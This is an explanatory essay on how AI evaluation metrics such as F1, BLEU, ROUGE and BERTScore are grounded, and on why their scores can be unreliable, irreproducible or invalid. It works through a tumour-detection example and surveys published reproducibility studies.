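# Theoretical grounding and the reliability of AI evaluation metrics

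## What a metric is, and what makes one reliable, reproducible and valid

An evaluation metric is a calculation that turns the outputs of an AI system into a score. Researchers use metrics to compare systems, and companies use them to decide what to release. Governments also use them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several provisions of the EU's AI Act incorporate benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

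Some metrics are plain counts, like the share of exam questions a model gets right. Others combine several counts in a formula that somebody had to choose. New formulas often come with a plausible rationale but no explanation of why this formula, rather than another, represents what the metric is meant to measure. Such an explanation is the metric's theoretical grounding. Most of the vocabulary for discussing how much trust it adds to a score comes from educational and psychological testing.

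### Construct, test data, metric and decision

For example, a hospital might consider buying a program that flags scans which seem to show a tumour. The hospital cares about the program's ability to find tumours in its future patients. That ability is the construct, the property that the score should capture, and nobody can observe it directly. But the hospital can run the program on test data, such as 1,000 old scans for which biopsies or later check-ups settled the right answer. A metric then condenses the results into a number. Finally, the hospital decides whether to buy the program and whether a radiologist still needs to check the scans it clears.

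People often confuse these things. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) likewise argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists in general tend to treat a construct as identical to its operationalization, the procedure that yields the number. Even a simple word like "success" can refer to several constructs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether an AI agent handling customers' requests dealt with the task, whether it respected the company's policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action at all.

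### Four scores from one table

Suppose that 50 of the hospital's 1,000 scans show a tumour, and that the program flags 80 scans, 40 of them rightly. A confusion matrix sets out how often each prediction met each true answer:

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 910 (true negatives) | 920 |
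| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all scans that the program classifies correctly: (40 + 910) / 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged scans that really show a tumour: 40 / 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of tumours that the program flags: 40 / 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that sits closer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.80}{0.50 + 0.80} \approx 0.62$$

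So the program scores anything from 50% to 95%, with no error in the arithmetic. A program that never flagged anything would also reach 95% accuracy, because 950 of the scans are clear, and it would find no tumours. A program that flagged every scan would have perfect recall and a precision of 5%. Its F1 would be about 0.10, where an ordinary average of the two would come to 0.525, and this is the usual reason for preferring the harmonic mean. But F1 does not depend on the 910 correctly cleared scans at all, and it treats precision and recall alike whatever a missed tumour costs compared with a needless biopsy. (A utility matrix, which puts a value on each of the four cells, would bring those costs in.)

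Which metric matters depends on the decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, gives the example of hiring software in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One firm may want high recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may want high precision, to keep out unqualified ones.

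Generated text cannot be scored with such a table, because a good translation can take many forms. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE, a family of metrics chiefly for summaries, measures how many of a reference summary's words or word sequences appear in the system's summary. Both count overlapping words, but the construct of interest is quality, so a good paraphrase that avoids the reference's wording gets a low score on either.

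### Reliability: measuring again

The reliability of a metric is how little its score changes when someone measures the same thing again. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition of a replication, meaning what counts as measuring again, is universally correct, and that investigators have to choose one that fits how they intend to use the scores.

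The hospital could run the program twice on the same 1,000 scans. If the program is deterministic, both runs produce the same table, and reliability in this sense is perfect. The hospital could also draw 1,000 fresh scans, again with 50 tumours. If the program catches 80% of tumours in the long run, its recall on any 50 of them has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), about 5.7 percentage points, so a result of 74% or 86% would be normal. Or the hospital could ask other doctors to decide the right answers, which would add another source of variation. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the benchmark itself and accuracy generalized beyond it. The program's 95% is its exact accuracy on those 1,000 scans, but only an estimate of its accuracy on scans of next year's patients.

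Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise, writes an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Suppose the hospital compares many programs, each on its own sample of 50 tumours. The error variance of recall is about 32 (the square of 5.7). If the programs' long-run recalls differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, the true variance is 64 and reliability is 64 / 96, or 0.67. Twice as many tumours would halve the error variance and raise reliability to 0.80. The standard formula for lengthening a test k times, kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives the same result. If the programs are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same test on 50 tumours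 has a reliability of 4 / 36, about 0.11, so its ranking is mostly luck. The coefficient therefore depends on the metric, the test data and the group of systems, and a high value from one group does not carry over to another.

### Reproducibility: other people measuring

A score is reproducible when other people, following the published description, get the same score or at least reach the same conclusion. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range of closely related terms" with conflicting meanings, and draws on the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, for its definitions. That vocabulary defines repeatability as the precision of measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility as their precision under different conditions. ("Precision" here means how closely repeated measurements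 agree, which is unrelated to the 50% in the tumour example.) *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) stresses that neither term means much unless the conditions are specified.

Computer scientists added to the confusion. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM, their main professional society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences. Under the current definitions, another team reproduces a result by getting it with the original authors' code and data, and replicates it by getting it with independently developed materials. The difference matters for metrics. Anyone who runs the hospital's own scoring script will get an F1 of 0.62, even if the published description of the calculation leaves out a step. A team can find out whether the description is sufficient only by writing its own script from it.

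### Validity: measuring the right thing

A metric can be reliable and reproducible and still not measure what people think it measures. Suppose the 50 tumour scans came from a cancer centre whose machine prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and the 950 clear scans came from elsewhere and have no mark. A program that flags every marked scan would score 100% on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and would do so again if the test were repeated with the original script or a new one. But it would miss every tumour at a hospital whose machine prints no marks.

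Something similar has happened with AI agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing gives the same result every time, so that 38% is about as repeatable as a score can be.

Repeating a measurement cannot expose systematic error, or bias, because bias pushes scores in the same direction each time. Bias lowers validity, whereas random error scatters repeated scores and so lowers reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models that grade other models' text. The "true score" of classical test theory does not remove bias, since it is the average score over endless repetitions, bias included. Lee and Harris note that when bias varies between test takers, its variance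 counts as true-score variance in the reliability formula and so raises the coefficient.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. Peh and colleagues follow the testing profession in treating it as a property of that interpretation and use, not of the test. A recall of 80% may be decent evidence that the program would help as a second reader in the hospital that supplied the scans, but it is poor evidence that a clinic in another country can do without a radiologist.

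They also repeat two warnings from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the construct, as it would if none of the 50 tumours were small, and its scores may depend on something outside the construct, such as a mark in the corner of a scan. A later approach treats validation as an argument with several links, each of which needs its own evidence. For the hospital, these links run from the program's outputs to its score (which assumes the doctors settled the right answers correctly), from those 50 tumours to others like them, from archived scans to next year's patients, and from there to the decision to buy the program.

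Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components, and regard it as a matter of degree:

- Face validity: the measurements look plausible.
- Content validity: the procedure captures the whole of the construct, and only the construct.
- Convergent validity: the measurements correlate with other, already validated measurements of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the measurements do not vary in ways that suggest they have picked up some other construct.
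- Predictive validity: the measurements predict related properties that did not go into the calculation.
- Hypothesis validity: the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: using the measurements has consequences that people can accept.

Some measurement theorists object to making consequences part of validity, because they think what a score means is a separate question from whether anyone should use it.

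One of Jacobs and Wallach's cases shows several components of validity failing together. American health providers use software to pick patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Many of these models use a patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for the patient's needs. But people with poor access to care run up lower costs at the same level of need, so the number reflects access as well as illness, which is a failure of content validity. An analysis of one such model found that only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, the reverse of what known differences in health would suggest, and that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not in comparable health. The procedure looked reasonable on its face, and the costs themselves were not in dispute.

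### The reliability of the system is something else

In engineering, reliability is a machine's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this definition and asks the US government to have evaluators measure reliability alongside accuracy.

The two kinds of reliability are easy to confuse when a score changes between runs. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks on average, but one always fails the same 30 tasks while the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. On repeated runs, the first agent always scores 70, and the second agent's score varies with a standard deviation of about 4.6. That variation comes from the agent's behavior, and the metric, a count of completed tasks, measures it correctly. To check whether the scoring also adds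 variation, an evaluator can score the saved outputs of a single run twice, since any change must then come from the scoring.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails unpredictably, although the first is far easier to repair or work around. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and divided system reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for the first three improved only slightly. The reliability of a metric is separate from that of the system it measures, so a hospital can use a perfectly reliable metric to find that a program is unreliable.

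### Three senses of grounding

People who say that a metric has a theoretical basis can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the metric's number is a quantity in the world, with a unit such as hours, money or bits. The model is metrology, which combined standard units with axioms such as the additivity of length (Perrier, 2025, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*). For the tumour program, such a metric would be the number of radiologists' hours it saves per thousand scans. Not every useful measurement works this way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a spectrum from representational measurement, which expresses objects and their relationships in numbers, to pragmatic measurement. Jacobs and Wallach classify a person's height as representational and socioeconomic status as pragmatic. A metric's place on this spectrum also affects its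 scale type, meaning which calculations on its scores make sense.

The grounding may instead be a value function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is for a given person or group. If the hospital judges one missed tumour to be as bad as 20 false alarms, the program's 10 misses and 40 false alarms are together as bad as 240 false alarms, and the results of the program that never flags anything are as bad as 1,000. The formula follows from the hospital's judgement, so a hospital with different values would get a different one.

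A metric can also be derived by writing down conditions that any acceptable score must meet and working out which formulas meet them. Suppose the score must rise when a false alarm becomes a correct clearance. This rules out recall, which does not change. Suppose it must also stay the same when more healthy scans are added and all are correctly cleared. This rules out accuracy, which goes up. Finally, suppose it must fall when a tumour that the program misses is added. This rules out precision. Of the four metrics, only F1 meets all three conditions. Other formulas also meet them, including true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives, which gives the same program 0.44 instead of 0.62.

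## Why new metrics are often proposed without theory

The three conditions that single out F1 can be stated in a few lines, but papers that introduce or use a metric rarely include anything like them, and many give no reason for the metric at all. Machine translation is the clearest example. Researchers in that field have used BLEU for more than twenty years and complained about it for most of that time.

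### What researchers report

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 papers that compared translation systems, all from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020. During that decade researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, with evidence that they matched human judgements better than BLEU did. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, and only RIBES and chrF appeared in more than two. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the 769 papers, and 74.3% used it with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%.

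The choice of metric can change a paper's conclusion. In a 2020 competition for Japanese-to-English translation, NiuTrans scored 26.6 on BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5, a statistically significant difference. On chrF, which counts overlapping sequences of characters instead of words, Tohoku-AIP-NTT led by 0.536 to 0.535, which was not a significant difference. Human judges also ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

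In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) found a similar pattern in 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, while COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, appeared in 10.4%.

By 2025, the organisers of the field's main annual competition were ranking most systems by an average of five scores, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Two scores came from language models that grade translations, and three from networks trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers fell back on a variant of chrF only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that the newer metrics work for those languages. Human evaluation takes precedence over the automatic ranking, but it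 typically covers only 18 systems per language pair. The automatic ranking helps to select those systems and is the final result for the rest.

The new formula is not obviously better grounded than the old one. Kocmi and colleagues do justify parts of it. They argue that metrics that use a human reference translation fail in different ways from metrics that don't, so a mixture should balance their errors. But these reasons concern the known faults of metrics, not what makes a translation good, and the five scores are simply weighted equally. For English to Egyptian Arabic, both language models graded Gemini 2.5 Pro above Shy-hunyuan-MT, while all three trained metrics ranked them the other way round. With equal weights, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Gemini eighth.

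Reviews of other areas suggest the same. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from 2023 on systems that generate text and found 634 uses of an automatic metric. No rationale was given for 76.9% of these uses. Another 10.3% were justified as following earlier work, and just five by citing a correlation with human judgements. The rest had some other reason, such as measuring fluency.

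*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The creators of 78.2% of them defined what they wanted to measure, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not separately record how many creators justified their metric. The 53.4% is the nearest figure, but it is probably too high because it includes creators who argued that their tasks were realistic, which doesn't justify how the tasks were scored. The percentages are also somewhat rough, since agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers.

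McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications for *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which covers properties such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They concluded that in many cases researchers neither explained their choice of metric nor showed that they had considered alternatives, though they did not give a count. They point out that this lack of justification is hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which requires the documentation of high-risk systems to describe why the performance metrics are appropriate.

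A missing rationale is not always a fault. Exact matching, the most common metric in Bean and colleagues' sample, counts the answers that agree with the answer key, and using it to score arithmetic questions needs little explanation. A rationale matters more when a formula combines several quantities or stands in for something that can't be counted directly, such as translation quality.

### Why formulas come more easily than reasons

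Inventing a formula takes minutes. The tumour program has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80. Anyone could take their geometric mean instead of the harmonic mean and get 0.63, or use F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and get 0.71. Giving recall more weight makes sense because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but that doesn't explain why recall should get exactly as much extra weight as F2 gives it. Justifying that amount would require finding out how much harm missed tumours and needless biopsies do, which takes far longer than writing the formula.

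Many inventors of metrics have little reason to work out a theory, because if they use a metric in only one paper, they have to convince only that paper's reviewers. McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers typically developed metrics to measure how well their own work had succeeded. Schmidtová and colleagues counted 76 new metrics in their sample, but the inventors had named and proposed only eight for future use.

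A new metric also has no earlier scores to compare with. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the translation papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, a practice that had been rare before 2015. BLEU scores from different papers are often not comparable, but Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using BLEU to make such comparisons, and because a difference in BLEU seems easier to interpret than a difference in an unfamiliar score. Reviewers add to the pressure to use BLEU. In 2017, one was "rather suspicious" of authors who had reported only METEOR, a rival metric. Authors don't have to defend using BLEU, but if they switch, they have to defend the new metric and lose the comparison with earlier results.

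When authors defend a metric for generated text, they usually point to human ratings. Wei (2019) said in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* that the application of such metrics depends entirely on studies of their correlation with human judgement. These studies are useful, but the correlation can vary a great deal with the ratings used. Cavalin and colleagues found that BLEU's average correlation was 0.43 with one kind of human rating, over three language pairs, and about zero with another kind, over eight language pairs.

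They then computed BLEU for each sentence and averaged the scores. This one change raised the two correlations to 0.78 and 0.73. BLEU normally pools the word counts of all sentences before computing a score, which gives long sentences more influence. The higher correlations are a good practical reason to average, but they are not a theory of translation quality, because they don't explain why a five-word sentence should count as much as a fifty-word one.

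Finally, many constructs are contested. Bean and colleagues judged that about half of the definitions in their sample concerned contested phenomena, such as harmlessness. Perrier argues more generally that AI attributes like intelligence, fairness and alignment overlap or lack a clear definition, so there is little theoretical basis for combining them or even for ranking systems. If people disagree about what counts as harmless, mathematics cannot yield one correct formula for harmlessness. Authors could still say whose idea of harm they have adopted and derive a metric from that, but picking a convenient proxy is quicker and offends fewer people.

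### Estimating error takes little theory

Researchers often only want to know how many errors a model will make on new data of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this requires little measurement theory because it is a statistical estimation problem.

Suppose that a model f receives n test cases, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and that a function ℓ gives the size of the error on each case. The average error on the test is

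$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and the quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population from which the cases came. By the law of large numbers, the first approaches the second as n grows, provided that the cases are independent random draws from that population and that nobody used them to build the model. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the tumour program's 50 errors in 1,000 scans give an estimate of 0.05. Nobody needs a theory of what it means to be good at finding tumours.

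But the argument works just as well for other choices of ℓ. The hospital that judged a missed tumour to be as bad as 20 false alarms gets 240 / 1,000, or 0.24 per scan, which is an equally sound estimate of its own expected value. We can use statistics to estimate how close each number is likely to be to its long-run average, but not to decide which of the two the hospital should care about.

Most people who cite a benchmark want to claim more than an expected error, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that would support various wider claims. In somewhat simplified form:

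| Claim | Conditions that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model will make about as many errors on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| It is good at the task in general | The benchmark's problem describes the task, the data represent it, and the metric reflects success at it |
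| No model could do much better | Researchers have tried sufficiently diverse models on enough data, and have measured the relevant features |
| People should follow a certain rule for acting on the scores | The rule reflects what the outcomes are worth, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

The conditions are cumulative, since a claim about a task in general also depends on the claims about new data and other benchmarks. They are sufficient only together, though weaker versions may be enough for some purposes.

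ImageNet, the image classification contest that helped start the deep learning boom, shows where the choice of metric begins to matter. Each image has one official label out of 1,000, although roughly a fifth of the images have several plausible ones. The contest therefore lets a model make five guesses and counts the answer as correct if the official label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog on a street with a mailbox and a street sign in view. The score is a fine estimate of how often the official label will be among five guesses, but its use as a measure of how well a model recognises what is in a picture needs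 to be justified.

When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet rankings as a sign of progress in image classification, but advise caution about the error rates.

A claim that something is impossible needs even more support. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used years of survey data to predict how American teenagers' lives had turned out. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This is solid evidence about those models and data, but to conclude that nobody can predict teenagers' grades, researchers would also have to rule out that the survey missed important factors or covered too few families.

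### Whether theory has to come first

Economists had this argument in the 1940s. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell had published a large study of business cycles that measured the ups and downs of many economic series with as little theory as possible. In *Measurement Without Theory*, Koopmans (1947) objected that choosing what to measure requires theory. For part of their analysis, Burns and Mitchell had picked seven series, including pig iron production and railroad stock prices, and had justified the choice in a few lines. Koopmans allowed that these might be the best possible choices, but argued that a series should be chosen for its relevance, which depends on some idea of what causes the fluctuations and how they affect people. Wide swings in short-term interest rates, for instance, may be unimportant if employment stays stable. He also complained that Burns and Mitchell computed largely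 the same measures for every series, whatever its economic nature. A similar complaint applies to researchers who report BLEU or F1 out of habit.

Koopmans was less strict than his title suggests. He compared Burns and Mitchell to Kepler, who found regularities in planetary motion that Newton's laws later explained, and he called their book an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics. He wanted economists to pursue measurement and theory together, not to stop measuring until the theory was ready.

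The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature*, is a well-known case of people measuring something well before they had a satisfactory theory of it. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and their makers assumed that the liquid expanded evenly as it got hotter. They couldn't check this without already knowing the temperature. According to figures from the book in NYU's lecture notes, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water that all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling would read 50, 44 and 26 at the same temperature in between.

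Scientists worked their way out of this problem gradually. On The HPS Podcast, Chang discussed epistemic iteration, his term for starting from an imperfect position and using what one learns to correct it. Scientists used crude thermometers to study heat, and what they found helped them build better ones. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and physicists could then work out how inaccurate their existing instruments were.

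Before that, scientists had to rely largely on agreement between instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, says that each of the rival standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

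Researchers defend AI metrics in a similar way. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports the share of translations that score at least 80 on MQM, a scale based on the errors in a translation, with a language model as the judge. The paper justifies the cut-off by saying that people widely consider 80 good enough for use. To show that the results don't depend on this choice, the researchers also computed average MQM scores and asked the judge for a simple overall grade, and the order of the models remained stable. This is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between measurements from a cooling object and a piece of clay. Those two methods are unlikely to share an error because they work on different physical principles. A language model that overrates fluent mistranslations, however, may do so under all three kinds of scoring.

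There are other reasons to doubt that AI metrics will improve as thermometers did. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity that many instruments could track, but translation quality may not be a single quantity. Developers can also tune AI systems to score well on a metric, a problem that thermometer makers did not face. Kocmi and colleagues warn that some developers had optimised their translation systems for the metrics used in the WMT25 ranking, which can raise scores without improving translations.

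Chang's history shows that a metric can be worth using before anyone can fully justify it. But iteration only works if people use a measure, find where it goes wrong and revise it. Most of the 108 translation metrics never went through this process, because hardly anyone used them after the papers that introduced them.

### Adoption and trust

None of these reviews tested whether theoretical grounding makes people more likely to adopt a metric or trust its scores. The closest evidence is about how people choose metrics in general. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022) used 18 interviews and a survey of 61 text generation practitioners to examine how goals, community norms and practical constraints shape their choices. According to Schmidtová and colleagues, it found pressure towards a "kitchen sink" approach, in which researchers report many existing metrics despite knowing their limits.

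The history of BLEU suggests that higher correlation with human judgements is not enough to get a new metric adopted, since individual authors ignored most of the metrics that had it. WMT adopted new metrics faster, perhaps because its organisers could choose them for every participant at once, so nobody lost the ability to compare results by switching. But they chose the replacements for their agreement with human ratings, so this doesn't show whether theoretical grounding matters. Researchers could easily test that directly by giving people the same scores for the same systems, explaining to only half of them where the formula comes from, and seeing whether the two groups rely on the scores differently.

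## How one metric gives different numbers

Different teams would often give the same outputs different BLEU scores, but researchers who keep using BLEU to compare their results with earlier ones assume the scores would match. A team that reports a metric has to prepare the text, choose a software package, run the model, pick the test items and sometimes choose another model as judge, and each of these steps can change the score.

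### Preparing the text

ROUGE counts shared words, but software packages differ in what they treat as the same word. Suppose the reference is "the dogs barked loudly" and the system's output is "a dog barks loudly". Only "loudly" matches, so ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, is 25%. But some packages first reduce words to their stems, which turns "dogs" into "dog" and both "barked" and "barks" into "bark". Three of the four words then match, so ROUGE-1 is 75%.

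Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) built *CiteBench*, a benchmark for systems that write the passages of scientific papers that describe earlier work. Scores rose by about 3 points when they switched to the ROUGE package an earlier paper had used. That package stems words by default, and their original one doesn't. Differences in how the packages split text into words and treat very common words also had some effect.

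Three points is a large difference on this benchmark. On one of its datasets, copying the first three sentences of the cited papers' abstracts scored 13.3 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, and the best trained model scored 16.5. Switching packages could have raised a score about as much as replacing the copied sentences with that model's output.

Matt Post had described the same problem for BLEU in 2018. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) reports that Post considered differences in preprocessing the most serious cause, especially differences in how teams split the reference translations into words. Papers often left these details out. Teams also set BLEU's parameters differently and used different versions of a test set. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reported similar omissions for ROUGE,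 along with packages that computed it incorrectly.

Post also released SacreBLEU, a program that handles the preprocessing itself and prints a short signature of its settings for authors to include in their papers. BERTScore, a newer metric, has a similar identifier. Conferences now ask authors to fill in reproducibility checklists.

### Newer metrics have the same problem

BERTScore is one of several metrics that use BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn words into vectors, so that a paraphrase can score well without sharing the reference's words. Chen and colleagues hoped that these metrics would be easier to reproduce than BLEU, since their inventors should have known about its problems. They reran four of them, using the inventors' code and data where possible, to check the published correlations with human ratings, and found problems with three.

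A rerun of MoverScore matched the published correlations exactly for five of seven language pairs but gave slightly lower values for Finnish and Latvian. MoverScore's inventors explained privately that they had changed the preprocessing for these two languages, which nobody could have worked out from the paper or the code. BaryScore's inventors had reported that it beat MoverScore on every language pair they tested, but the correlations they gave for MoverScore were about 0.05 too low. In the rerun, MoverScore did better than BaryScore on half of the pairs.

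Rerunning the code for SentSim reproduced the published results exactly, but those results were wrong. The code read the wrong column of a data file, so it compared SentSim with the translation system's own confidence instead of with human ratings. With the right column, the average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.45, below the rival metrics that SentSim had seemed to beat. For English to German, it fell from 0.48 to 0.06. Chen and colleagues found the mistake by reading the code, because rerunning it could only repeat the mistake.

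MoverScore and BaryScore also use more elaborate mathematics than BERTScore. BERTScore matches each word with its nearest counterpart, while the other two use optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. But when all three used the same BERT model, they performed about equally well.

Some apparently minor choices mattered at least as much. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of treating very common words, and the standard deviation of MoverScore's correlations with human ratings was typically 2% to 4% of the mean. For a mean correlation of 0.7, that gives a 95% range 0.06 to 0.11 wide. MoverScore's default treatment of punctuation and word fragments worked best for English, but for other languages it worked best in only 2 of 16 cases. A small published advantage may therefore come from preprocessing that happens to suit the test data rather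 than from the theory behind the formula.

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, found similar gaps when they reran summarization metrics on 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated. BERTScore's correlation with coherence ratings was 0.16, against a published 0.28, but its correlation with factual consistency ratings was 0.27, against a published 0.11. They suspected that the model versions or how the text was split had differed, but couldn't confirm it. They also couldn't replicate the ROUGE results exactly, because the original paper didn't explain how it combined several reference summaries. Averaging over the references, for instance, gives a different score from taking the best match.

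### Settings that go unreported

Evaluations of language models involve many more choices. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to two different evaluation packages. One package can ask the model to write the letter of its answer, for example, while another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option.

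Readers usually can't check for such differences. Batzner and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 published results, which came in 31 formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and only 27% included the name of the platform that ran the model.

They also tested whether complete records are enough. They took three models and 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, reran all 42 combinations on their own machines, and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. Most scores agreed, but they found several kinds of discrepancy.

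In one benchmark, the task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same product. Two runs used the same files, instructions and random seed, and numbered their items from the same list of 1,000 identifiers, but had no items in common. A new version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the rows in a different order, so the same random draw picked different products.

The model Pythia scored zero in the official run of a reasoning benchmark because its answers began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. The official records therefore showed empty answers. A local run recorded non-empty answers and gave low but non-zero scores. The official run had gone through a commercial provider and the local one had not, which may be why the answers began differently.

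On a third benchmark, which deliberately lets models answer with some randomness, the two runs agreed on about 92% of scores. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, came from numerical precision, the model version, or something else in the software that ran the model.

Official guidance now covers much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings, and to keep complete logs. It warns that providers may offer the same model with different context lengths, or in a compressed form that performs worse. It suggests first comparing a small trial run with published results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. But NIST's *Towards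 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent practices for this as "only beginning to emerge".

### Randomness in the model

Some disagreement between runs is normal. If a model has probability p of getting an item right on any one run, two runs agree on that item with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

because either both are right or both are wrong. With p = 0.9, two runs agree on 82% of items, and with p = 0.5 on only half. If every item had the same p, agreement of 92% would correspond to a p of about 0.04 or 0.96. When some items are easier than others, agreement is higher than the formula gives for the average p. The 92% that Batzner and colleagues observed is thus roughly what one would expect from a model that rarely gets the facts right, and doesn't point to a fault.

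Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness but doesn't always remove it. A provider may process several users' requests together, for example, and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. Evaluators can run each item several times, but must then decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, independently on each attempt, and tries each one three times. Its average score is 60%. If a task counts as solved when at least two attempts succeed, the score is 65%. If one success is enough, it is 94%. The right choice depends on the use. The 94% may matter to a programmer who can test three suggestions and keep the one that works. The 60% is more relevant to a patient who gets one answer from a medical chatbot.

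### The sample of test items

Just as the tumour program's recall depended on which tumours were in the test, an accuracy p measured on n independently drawn items has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is larger for tests with several questions about the same passage, since a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong.

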